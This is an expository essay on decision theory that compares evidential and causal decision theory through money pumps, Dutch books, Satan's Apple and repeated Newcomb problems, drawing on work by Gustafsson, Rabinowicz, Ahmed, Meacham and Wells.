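# Testing Decision Theories by Money Pumps and Long-Run Losses

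## What the theories say and what counts as losing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To apply it, the agent lists each option's possible outcomes, assigns each a number for how good it is, and averages the numbers, weighting each by the outcome's probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses the probability of each outcome given that she chooses the option, so her choice counts as evidence about the world. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she keeps her beliefs fixed about whatever her choice cannot influence and compares options only by their expected effects.

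Evidentialists and causalists, the followers of the two theories, often make the same choices. For situations where they choose differently, each side has designed betting games in which agents on the other side earn less on average or pay for something they could have kept for free. The question is whether such losses, when foreseeable, show that the poorer agents chose irrationally.

### Options, states and two ways to take an average

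An option is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a full description of how the outcomes she cares about depend on her options, and she cannot influence which state is actual. The philosopher David Lewis called such a description a "dependency hypothesis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* explains. An option and a state together determine an outcome. Probabilities measure how confident the agent is, and utilities measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another.

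Utility is normally not the same as money. A poor man may sensibly refuse to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a rich man accepts, because a further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* takes this example from Bernoulli, who published it in 1738. The betting games assume that every dollar is worth as much to the agent as the one before, so expected utility is the same as expected money.

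Let K stand for a state, A for an option, and u(A, K) for the dollars the agent gets if she chooses A in state K. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, writes the value of an option under the two theories as follows, adding up over all the states:

Evidential value: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

Causal value: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The formulas differ only in the probability they use. P(K) is the agent's confidence that the state obtains. P(K | A) is her confidence that it obtains given that she chooses A, which is P(K and A) divided by P(A). The value given by the first formula is also called the option's expected return. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis coined the term "V-rationality" for the view that a rational agent maximizes V.

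If choosing an option gives no evidence about the state, then P(K | A) equals P(K) for every state and the two formulas give the same number. They can differ when a choice is evidence of a state it does not cause. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with the tobacco companies' old suggestion that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both. Suppose an agent believes this. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and she thinks the probability of cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she does not. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. An evidentialist should apparently abstain. Under the causal formula, the value of smoking is exactly 1 higher than that of abstaining, whatever probability she gives to cancer, because smoking adds 1 in every state.

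Evidentialists can reply that if the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence of the gene, and smoking gives her no more. P(K | A) then equals P(K), and both formulas favour smoking. Many of the betting games are designed to block this reply by stipulating a predictor who has forecast the agent's choice with known reliability and set the payoffs before she makes it. Newcomb's problem is the best-known example.

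As Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, CDT is a family of theories. These theories agree that an agent should take an option that pays more than its alternative in every state, but they disagree about some cases where no option does.

### A coin toss that both sides agree about

The two camps agree about Wells's Coin Toss, unlike the games that follow. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying brings no advantage.

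| Option | Heads (check) | Tails (invoice) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Buy the box for $3,000 | +$3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

The agent's choice is not evidence about the coin, so evidentialists and causalists both assign the check a probability of one half. Both therefore value buying at 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × (−7,000) = −2,000 and taking the box for free at 0.5 × 6,000 + 0.5 × (−4,000) = 1,000.

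Wells imagines two agents who face this choice once a month for many months. Dudley always buys and loses $2,000 a month on average. Watson always takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a month on average. The check turns up for Dudley as often as for Watson, so nobody would blame the gap on unfair treatment. Dudley is poorer because he pays $3,000 each month for nothing, and his long-run loss is therefore good evidence that buying is a bad choice.

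The inference works here because the comparison is fair. How well an agent does depends on both her choice and the state in which she makes it, and she does not bring about the state. Wells therefore trusts an argument from average wealth only where the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed. Otherwise, the averages can easily mislead. In a comparison from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but nobody becomes rich by upgrading. Much of the dispute between evidentialists and causalists is about whether the games with predictors resemble the coin toss or this comparison between passengers.

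### What it means to face the same choice many times

The monthly rounds make an average easier to picture. Wells stipulates that the agent believes each round is a one-off decision, and that before the next round she forgets all her earlier choices and their results. If she remembered fifty months of play, she would have evidence in the fifty-first that she lacked in the first, so she would no longer face the same choice.

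Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explains the purpose of the device through a dialogue between Erica, an evidentialist, and Chloe, a causalist. Erica holds that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose every time the same choice comes up. We can therefore replace a question about one uncertain choice with a question about a long series of them, whose average result is practically certain.

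Chloe adds a further condition, which Erica accepts, that no choice may affect the predictions in later rounds. If turning down money today caused a predictor to be more generous tomorrow, a causalist would weigh the later gain against the money given up. Under this condition, the predictor could have made all the predictions before the first round.

These conditions don't settle which long run to look at. If an agent chooses A in every round of a series, each state K should turn up in the proportion P(K | A). Chloe first suggests that a fair comparison needs a series in which both agents meet each state K equally often, in the proportion P(K). For Coin Toss the two proportions are the same. For a game with a reliable predictor they can be very different, because one agent's series may contain far more money than the other's. The disagreement about the formulas then becomes a disagreement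 about which series to compare, and more rounds won't settle it.

### What the law of large numbers supports

The weak law of large numbers links the expected payoff to the actual average. It applies to a series of independent rounds with the same possible payoffs and the same probabilities. If μ is the expected payoff of one round, then for any margin ε greater than zero, the probability that the average payoff per round lies within ε of μ approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

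Convergence can be quick. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the probability that a fair coin lands tails in 40% or fewer of its tosses as 0.377 for 10 tosses, 0.028 for 100, and less than 0.000001 for 1,000. By symmetry, the same figures hold for heads. They are also the chances that Watson has made no profit after 10, 100, and 1,000 months, because he breaks even when exactly 40% of his boxes contain the check.

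So the law supports the claim that Watson will almost certainly do well and Dudley badly if they play for long enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is not a certainty, since even an event with probability 1 may fail to happen. It also questions why averages over many repetitions should guide decisions that people make once or a few times, such as whom to marry.

Another difficulty is that the limit ignores any finite number of early decisions. An agent could choose the worst option in each of her first 10^100 decisions and the best one ever after, and her average would converge to the same value as that of an agent who always chose well. The blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* raises this problem and answers that the speed of convergence matters more than the limit to anyone with a finite life. A commenter there adds that the law of large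 numbers concerns the average, not the total. If someone wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin, her average winnings per toss shrink towards zero, but her total typically drifts away from zero by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses that is about $100 either way.

The condition that earlier choices do not affect later rounds also matters. Suppose an investment pays back ten times the stake with probability 20% and otherwise loses everything, so that the expected payback is twice the stake. An investor who stakes her whole fortune ten times in a row has an expected fortune 1,024 times the original, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts her probability of bankruptcy at 0.9999998976. A second investor receives a fresh £100,000 every year for ten years and stakes only that. One success is enough for her to match what she would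 have had by leaving the money in an account without interest, and her chance of at least one success is about 89%. The first investor does not face the same choice ten times, because what she can stake depends on how the earlier rounds went. Her case is consistent with the law, but it shows that a strategy can have the higher expected payoff even though it will almost certainly leave her poor.

### Three kinds of loss

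"Losing" can mean several things in these arguments, and they do not carry equal weight. In the mildest sense, an agent loses if she gains less than a rival with a different strategy, even if she ends up $1,000 richer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) argues that no theory can avoid such losses in every situation, because for any theory one can imagine a game that rewards people simply for following another. Weatherson similarly holds that for almost any pair of theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases.

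It is more serious to take an option with a negative expected return when one could have declined it and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that just paying the followers of a rival theory is not enough to produce a loss of this kind. They also give a practical reason for taking such losses more seriously. Followers of a theory that does poorly only in Newcomb's problem lose very little, since they are unlikely ever to meet the predictor, but someone who can be relied on to hand over money gives other people a reason to seek her out.

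Evidentialists and causalists disagree about how to calculate expectations, so they can disagree about whether a choice has an expected loss. Before making a purchase, a causalist may calculate an expected gain, while an onlooker who knows what she will choose calculates an expected loss. For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer find a sure loss more convincing. An agent suffers a sure loss if she ends up poorer in every state. This counts against her if she could have avoided it, but an unavoidable loss, such as a tax, doesn't show that she reasoned badly. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. A money pump is a similar series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's own standards, that leaves her paying for what she could have kept for free.

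Dudley's expected loss is not a sure loss, since he gains $3,000 in half of the months. But whichever way the coin lands, he ends up $3,000 worse off than if he had taken the box for free. A choice can therefore be certain to turn out worse than its alternative without being certain to lose money.

### The disputed principle

The principle at issue is that it is irrational to follow a strategy if one can know in advance that another available strategy does better on average.

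Ahmed and Price (2010), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, say that the best-known argument for EDT rests on this kind of foreknowledge, because we can know in advance that evidentialists will get the better return in games like Newcomb's. The conclusion of this "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is that causalists choose irrationally. Weatherson quotes a version from the paper as published in 2012, and most of the steps in that version are uncontroversial. One strategy has the higher average return, everyone can see that it does, and so causalists are committed to an option that foreseeably does worse. People dispute the last step, from "foreseeably does worse on average" to "is irrational".

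An evidentialist cannot defend that step just by insisting that rational agents maximize expected return. Wells objects that this assumes EDT is true, since expected return and evidential value are the same quantity. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, which proposes that some agents are richer than others because they choose more rationally. That explanation is clearly right for Watson and Dudley. A causalist who accepts it there but rejects it in Newcomb's problem has to explain how the cases differ. She could deny that rational choice has any connection with how much money one can expect to end up with, but even the causalist in Gallow's dialogue finds that too drastic.

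## Circular preferences: the original money pump and its limits

The original money pump involves no probabilities, so evidentialists and causalists can assess it in the same way. It targets people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Sixty dollars for the same contract

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a job negotiation in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean has two other contracts on the desk: B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are only $500 apart, the candidate chooses by prestige, so she prefers A to B and B to C. A difference of $1,000 outweighs prestige, so she prefers C to A.

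The dean hints that he could replace A with C for $20, and she pays. He then offers to replace C with B for another $20, and finally B with A for the same price. She accepts both times. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

Preferences like hers can arise naturally. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives the example of a lawn that people can cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so someone who considers one crossing at a time always prefers another. Yet she may also prefer the untouched lawn to the worn lawn that a great many crossings would leave.

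The story assumes that the candidate will pay something to get what she prefers. Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, however small, so the payment can always be smaller than that margin.

Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument more strictly than the story suggests. Such an argument has to show that someone who violates a proposed requirement of rationality, but is otherwise rational, could end up paying for something she could have kept for free. She must also have known from the start which offers she would get and what would follow from each answer. Without this condition, the loss would prove little, since a perfectly rational person can lose money to someone who knows more.

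Real deans seldom behave like this, but that doesn't matter on this definition. Gustafsson holds that whether a person's preferences are rational cannot depend on which situations she happens to face. If her preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

### How foresight stops the pump

The candidate in the story considers each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the dean announces all three offers beforehand and says he will stop as soon as she declines one. She can now use backward induction. She works out what she would do at the last offer, treats that as settled, and reasons back to the present.

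If she held B, having paid $40, she would pay another $20 for A. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, having paid $20. So she knows that accepting the dean's opening offer will leave her with C less $20, which she prefers to A. She accepts it and then declines B. She has paid for a contract she prefers to her original one, without being exploited.

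As Rabinowicz notes, the result would be different if she preferred A less $60 to C less $20. Once she started trading, she would then complete the cycle, so she would decline the first offer and keep A for free. The pump fails in both cases. The philosopher Frederic Schick raised this objection in 1986, and many came to believe that foresight protects people with circular preferences.

In 1997 Rabinowicz showed that a candidate who looks ahead can still be pumped. Suppose the dean makes three offers in all, and if the candidate declines one, he repeats it next time. She will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because she prefers it to what she has and no more offers follow. Knowing this, she has no reason to decline earlier offers. If she declines the first, she will make two trades instead of three and end with B less $40. She prefers A less $60, so she makes all three trades even though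 she foresees the result.

But this reasoning requires her to predict that she will choose rationally even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Someone who has just made a mistake may well doubt that she will do better next time. If she expects further mistakes, she can no longer make the prediction that supports her earlier choice.

### Paying to be left alone

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this weak point by reversing the order of the offers. In their "upfront" pump the candidate starts with A, and the dean begins by asking her to pay him to go away. Accepting any offer ends the negotiation, while declining leads to the next offer. With a payment of $20, the decision tree looks like this:

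| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 and keep A | A less $20 | The dean offers B |
| Exchange A for B | B | The dean offers C |
| Exchange A for C | C | She keeps A for free |

She would accept C if the dean offered it, since she prefers C to A. So when the dean offers B, she is in effect choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, then, she is choosing between A less $20 and B. She prefers A less $20, so she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by declining three times.

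This argument works even if she would not trust herself after a mistake. Suppose that declining to pay the $20 is rational. Then she has made no mistake when she is offered B, and she still trusts her own judgment. If declining B were rational too, she would expect to end with C. But she prefers B to C, so declining B is not rational, and she would take B. She prefers A less $20 to B, however, and could have had it by paying. Declining to pay is therefore irrational.

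The dean can charge her much more. If one cent never reverses any of her preferences, the dean can prepare about a hundred million offers that go round the circle repeatedly, each a cent cheaper than the one before. Reasoning backward as before, she accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep A.

One could object that the payment is sensible, because she can't make her later self decline B and C. Gustafsson agrees that it is sensible given her preferences, but he blames the preferences, because their circular structure prevents her from keeping A for free. He responds similarly to the objection that she could simply change her preferences: if she has to abandon her circular preferences to escape the pump, the argument against them has succeeded.

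Rabinowicz accepts that people with foresight can be money-pumped but doubts that this proves them irrational. He compares them with someone who has good evidence that she will be brainwashed into being too sceptical about some claim. She should not change her present beliefs to match the ones she expects to have later. Because the two sets of beliefs differ, a bookmaker can offer her bets now and after the brainwashing that together guarantee a loss, even though her present beliefs fit her evidence. If circular preferences can also have good grounds, as in the case of the lawn, exploitability alone may not be enough to show that they are irrational.

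### Plans, memory and what lies ahead

Backward induction relies on a premise that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this premise, whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on her earlier plans or missed opportunities. When the dean offers C in the upfront pump, the candidate compares C with A, exactly as she would if this were his only offer.

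Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, rejects this. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and follows it even when she would have chosen differently without it. The candidate could decide at the start to decline every offer, stick to that plan, and leave with A and all her money.

Gustafsson asks what happens when the dean offers C. If the agent still prefers C to A, all things considered, then keeping A means choosing against her own preference. The plan served her ends when she adopted it, but it no longer does. If adopting the plan has instead made her prefer A to C, she has given up the circular preferences. If adopting it has made her unable to accept C, then she had the option of binding herself at the start, which the pump as described does not include. The dean could also face someone who has this option but would lose a lot by using it. She would not use it, and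 the pump would work as before.

A more promising defence appeals to memory. In the original story, the candidate who holds B can remember that she had A for free a few minutes ago. She might prefer A minus $20 to B in an ordinary choice and still refuse to buy back what she has just given away. On this view her options are contracts with a history, such as "A, after being pumped for it", and her preferences among options described this way may not be circular.

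But such descriptions can excuse almost anything, because whatever someone chooses, we can find some detail of the history that makes it look consistent. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. By the time the candidate holds B, the free contract is gone, and refusing A because of it gives weight to a sunk cost.

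But history sometimes matters. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Once the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. This seems right, but it means that the argument against the candidate depends on more than the structure of the candidate's preferences. It also depends on the judgment that fairness is worth caring about but avoiding being pumped is not. Gustafsson accepts that he is restricting what people may rationally prefer.

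Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but he thinks rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality governs each action separately and not the whole series.

### Ahmed's defence of circular preferences

In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), Ahmed defends people with circular preferences without asking them to stick to plans. Under his proposed rule, self-regulation, the agent considers every outcome her available plans could bring and asks which she might choose if she could pick from all of them at once. She then avoids, if she can, any option that might lead through permissible choices to an outcome she would not have picked.

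In the upfront pump, the list contains A, A less $20, B and C. Someone with circular preferences has trouble choosing, since for every item there is another that she prefers. But she can still rule out A less $20, because she prefers A both to it and to B, the only item she likes less than A less $20. So she refuses to pay the dean, and the pump fails.

Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction also applies to this agent. If she refuses to pay, she will end up with B, and she prefers A minus $20 to B. Ahmed replies that even if this shows her to be irrational, she has not been exploited. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking whether circular preferences are rational, not whether they are expensive. But since she has lost nothing to the dean, the case against her now rests entirely on the reasoning in the proof.

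Gustafsson also builds a pump in which the candidate does pay. Suppose she has a lottery ticket with an equal chance of winning A, B or C. The dean offers to take $20 and leave her with the same chances. If she declines, the draw takes place, and he then offers, for $40, to exchange whatever she has won for the contract she prefers to it. She would trade A for C, B for A, or C for B.

She knows that she would accept any of these exchanges. If she declines now, she therefore has an equal chance of ending up with each of the three contracts, less $40. If she pays now, she has the same chances, less $20. She pays the $20, although she could have kept the ticket and its prize for free. Self-regulation, which requires her to avoid outcomes that she would not have picked from the whole list, doesn't help because both of her options lead to such an outcome.

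The money pump result applies to circular preferences under a particular set of assumptions, so it does not imply that all inconsistent behaviour is exploitable. Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show in *On money pumps* that behaviour can violate every standard consistency assumption and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

### Satan's Apple

So far, faulty preferences have been an obvious possible explanation for the agent's losses. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) describes an agent who comes to ruin even though nothing seems wrong with her preferences. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, and Eve may take as many as she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, which she wants to avoid above all.

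Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numbers to the story. The first slice is half the apple, the next is a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Eve values each slice at the fraction of the apple it contains, and expulsion at −10. Satan offers the slices one at a time at ever shorter intervals, so he has offered all of them within two minutes.

| What Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
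| Nothing | 0 |
| The first slice only | 0.5 |
| The first 100 slices | Almost 1 |
| Every slice | 1 − 10 = −9 |

For each slice, Eve does better to take it than to refuse it, whatever she does about the rest. If she takes finitely many of the others, this one will not get her expelled, and she gains by eating it. If she takes infinitely many of the others, God will expel her anyway, so she might as well have the extra apple. But if she takes every slice, she ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all.

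Eve's preferences are not circular, though her situation resembles going round a circle. One slice is better than none, two are better than one, and each further slice is an improvement, yet having all of the infinitely many slices is worse than having none. Her utilities still put every possible outcome in a consistent order. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes a money pump that works on agents like Eve and concludes that, unless someone can explain away their predicament, such cases show that money-pump arguments are invalid.

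What Eve should do depends on how she makes the decision. Suppose first that she has to choose a complete set of slices all at once. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that she then has no reason to take every slice. When someone chooses among finitely many outfits, and one pair of trousers improves every outfit, the best outfit must include those trousers. This reasoning requires a best outfit. Eve has no best set of slices, since she can improve any finite set by adding another slice. She should just take a large finite number.

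If Satan offers the slices one by one, Eve may be able to bind herself, which means fixing her later choices so that she cannot revise them. She could then commit to taking the first million slices and no more. If she cannot bind herself, her decision depends on how she thinks each choice will influence the later ones. If taking the first slice would cause her to take all the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it.

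The troubling case is when Eve can't bind herself and is sure that no choice influences any other. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every slice. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will again do better by taking the next slice Satan offers. They compare her with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one slice and wants only what is best for Eve. An adviser who can't influence the others should recommend taking his slice, but when they all do so, Eve is expelled.

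An evidentialist adviser who thinks the others are like him might refuse his slice, because his refusal is evidence that they will refuse theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causalists, do not accept this as a reason to refuse. Meacham rules out this reasoning by stipulating that, if Eve is an evidentialist, she does not treat any of her choices as evidence about the others. Evidentialists and causalists are then equally ruined.

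### Infinite books of bets

The same thing can happen with money. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man who will toss a fair coin until it lands tails and offers an infinite list of bets on how long this will take. The first bet pays $3 if tails comes on the first toss and costs $1 if tails never comes. The second costs $4 if tails comes on the first toss and pays $9 if it comes on the second. The third costs $10 if tails comes on the second toss and pays $21 if it comes on the third, and so on.

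Each bet has a positive expected value: $1.50 for the one that pays $3, 0.5 × (−4) + 0.25 × 9 = $0.25 for the one that pays $9, and $0.125 for the one that pays $21. But someone who takes them all is certain to lose a dollar. If tails comes on the first toss, she wins $3 and loses $4, and if it first comes on the second, she wins $9 and loses $10.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a Dutch book with infinitely many bets does not show that the person who accepts them is inconsistent. A Dutch book seems to expose an inconsistency because someone who judges each bet in a package favourable appears committed to judging the whole package favourable, but she has no such commitment when the package contains infinitely many bets.

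Gustafsson tries to protect money-pump arguments from a related case. An exploiter offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades. The agent can stop at any time and keep her gains, but if she accepts every offer, she has to return everything and pay a little extra. If rationality required her to accept every offer, she would know at the start that accepting leads to the loss, while declining lets her keep what she has. She should then decline, so rationality can't require her to accept every offer.

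The argument works because a single refusal ends the series. Eve cannot end her series by refusing a slice. If she expects to take all the later slices, refusing the first one leaves her with −9.5 instead of −9, so supposing that she should take every slice leads to no contradiction.

### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that some rational agents come to ruin because they can't bind themselves, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. Meacham generalizes their view into the Binding Principle, under which a decision theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues did not state the principle in this form, but one of them confirmed to Meacham that it matched his view.

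Meacham points out that the principle also strengthens the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT, because it removes some cases that causalists use in reply. In these cases, evidentialists lose money only because they learn something before they choose. An evidentialist who could bind herself beforehand would avoid the loss, so under the principle it doesn't count against EDT. Binding doesn't always help a causalist. If a predictor fixed the payoffs in Newcomb's problem before she was born, nothing she binds herself to now can affect them, and she earns less than the evidentialist even when both can bind themselves.

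He nevertheless rejects it. An agent who can bind herself has more options than one who can't, so she faces a different decision problem, and a theory that gives good advice in her problem may still give bad advice in the original one. Omniscience would also be useful, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice because it harms only people who are not omniscient. Meacham compares this case to that of agents who could avoid trouble by letting a random device choose for them. Most philosophers have not accepted that a theory may ignore agents who have no such device.

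He suggests replacing the Binding Principle with a weaker one, based on the idea that people ought to do something only if they can do it. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result does not count against any particular rule.

Even under this weaker principle, the standard theories can be faulted for what happens to Eve, because other rules would keep her in the Garden. One is Meacham's committal decision theory, which evaluates complete strategies by the beliefs and utilities that the agent had at the beginning. A complete strategy specifies what to do in every decision problem. The agent then does whatever a sufficiently good strategy prescribes. In effect, she acts as she would have bound herself to act, without having bound herself or made a plan. Eve, for example, might take 100 slices and stop.

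The rule also has drawbacks. Meacham considers an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule requires her to go even though she doubts she will abstain.

Committal decision theory also tells Eve to refuse the 101st slice, although taking it would make her better off whatever she does about the others. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, since her only reason to stop there comes from a strategy she evaluated from the beginning. A critic who blames the standard theories for Eve's ruin because committal decision theory avoids it must therefore give up separability. But the upfront pump also depends on separability. Without it, the candidate in the dean's office can decline all three offers, keep A for free, and go on preferring C to A.

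## Newcomb's problem played many times

Satan's Apple is equally bad for evidentialists and causalists, but in the usual version of Newcomb's problem the evidentialists earn almost nine times as much on average. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned the puzzle from the physicist William Newcomb and published it in 1969, as Gallow recounts in the book review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*.

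### The game and its average returns

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. She knows all this and how reliable he is, but not what he predicted.

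Suppose he is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

| Option | He expected one box | He expected two boxes | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxing has an expected return of 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000, and two-boxing has an expected return of 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Wells imagines that Eva and Casey each play once a month, with Eva always taking one box and Casey always taking both. Over a year, Eva can expect about $10.8 million and Casey about $1.2 million.

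The predictor does not have to be this good. If R is his reliability, one-boxing has the higher expected return when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, or when R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the threshold is only 0.55 even if the large prize is ten times the small one. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one. At that reliability, the expected return is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both.

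Near the threshold, however, it takes a great many rounds for the higher expected return to produce a reliable lead. At 51% accuracy, the expected returns per round are $510,000 for Eva and $491,000 for Casey, and after 100 independent rounds Eva would have only about a 58% chance of being ahead.

### A thousand dollars more in either case

Let p be the causalist's confidence that the opaque box is full. She uses the same p for both options because her choice can't influence what the predictor did yesterday. The causal value of one-boxing is p × 1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, so she doesn't need to know how reliable the predictor is.

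Nozick illustrated this with a friend who sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one through its open back. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows the friend would advise her to take both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty. By the same reasoning, every one-boxer could have done better, and Eva forgoes $1,000 each month, or $12,000 a year.

*Frustration and Delay* criticizes a popular way of putting this argument. Two-boxers often say that the $1,000 is free, because taking it doesn't affect whether they also get the million, and anyone who leaves it ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had taken it. The paper describes a game show in which a causalist turns down another $1,000 that is free in the same sense. A contestant must take one of two opaque boxes, A or B. The producers have scanned her brain to predict her choice, with at least 99% accuracy, and have put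 $1,000,000 in the box they expect her to leave. She can choose a box immediately or first accept $1,000, which affects neither the boxes' contents nor which box she will end up taking.

Suppose she thinks the million is equally likely to be in either box. The causal value of taking either A or B immediately is 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000. If she accepts the $1,000 first, she expects her later choice to match the forecast, as nearly everyone's does, so the causal value of accepting is only 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000. She therefore refuses the $1,000, chooses a box, and almost always gets nothing.

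A causalist can answer that the case for two-boxing rests on dominance, and that talk of free money was only a loose way of putting it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays more than one-boxing in every state, whereas accepting the $1,000 in the game show does not pay more than its alternatives in every state. If the million is in B and she is going to end up taking A, choosing B immediately would get her $1,000,000, while accepting gets her $1,000. This answer preserves the dominance argument, but two-boxers who give it can't defend their view just by saying that refusing free money is obviously foolish.

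### The argument from known poverty

At 90% reliability, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, as Ahmed and Price understand it, runs as follows:

1. One-boxers get $900,000 on average, and two-boxers get $101,000.
2. Anyone who understands the game can work this out before choosing.
3. So two-boxers choose an option that they can foresee will do worse on average.
4. It is irrational to choose such an option when a better one is available.
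5. So two-boxing is irrational, and CDT, which requires it, is false.

The first step requires no experiment because the averages follow from the description of the game. But it works only if the agent thinks the predictor's record applies to her. Neal notes that someone facing a 90% reliable predictor might think she belongs to an unusual minority the predictor can't read. If so, $900,000 isn't her own expected return, and she isn't facing Newcomb's problem in the intended sense.

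Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed this challenge in 1978, in one of the papers that founded CDT, and Lewis used it as the title of a 1981 paper. Both papers defended two-boxing, so the argument first became well known through people who thought they could answer it.

As Wells objected, evidentialists can't support the fourth step just by appealing to expected return, since that assumes EDT. They do better to treat the gap between $900,000 and $101,000 as a fact that needs explaining, like the gap between Watson and Dudley. But the inference from wealth to rationality fails if something other than rationality explains the gap better.

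### Blue eyes and brown envelopes of luck

Gibbard and Harper offered another explanation, the opportunity reply. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis made the same point from the two-boxers' side, saying that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions to be had when they chose.

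Wells supports it with a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one by looking at the agent's eyes. He puts in $1,000,000 if he judges that they are blue and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes just the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. In a typical month Blue gets $1,000,000 and Green gets $1,000, yet nobody would conclude that Blue chooses well. Blue gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the second box, and is rich because the observer rewards blue eyes.

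Wells applies the lesson to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the predictor scans the agent's brain for some neural property and fills the box only if he finds it. One-boxers usually have the property and two-boxers usually lack it. Eva is then in Blue's position, because she is rich as a result of having the kind of brain whose owners find full boxes.

The two games differ in an important way, though, because people know the colour of their own eyes. Green learns nothing new about the contents when she reaches for one box, so an evidentialist takes both boxes in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. The theory that recommends one-boxing there is an invented one he calls the insane theory.

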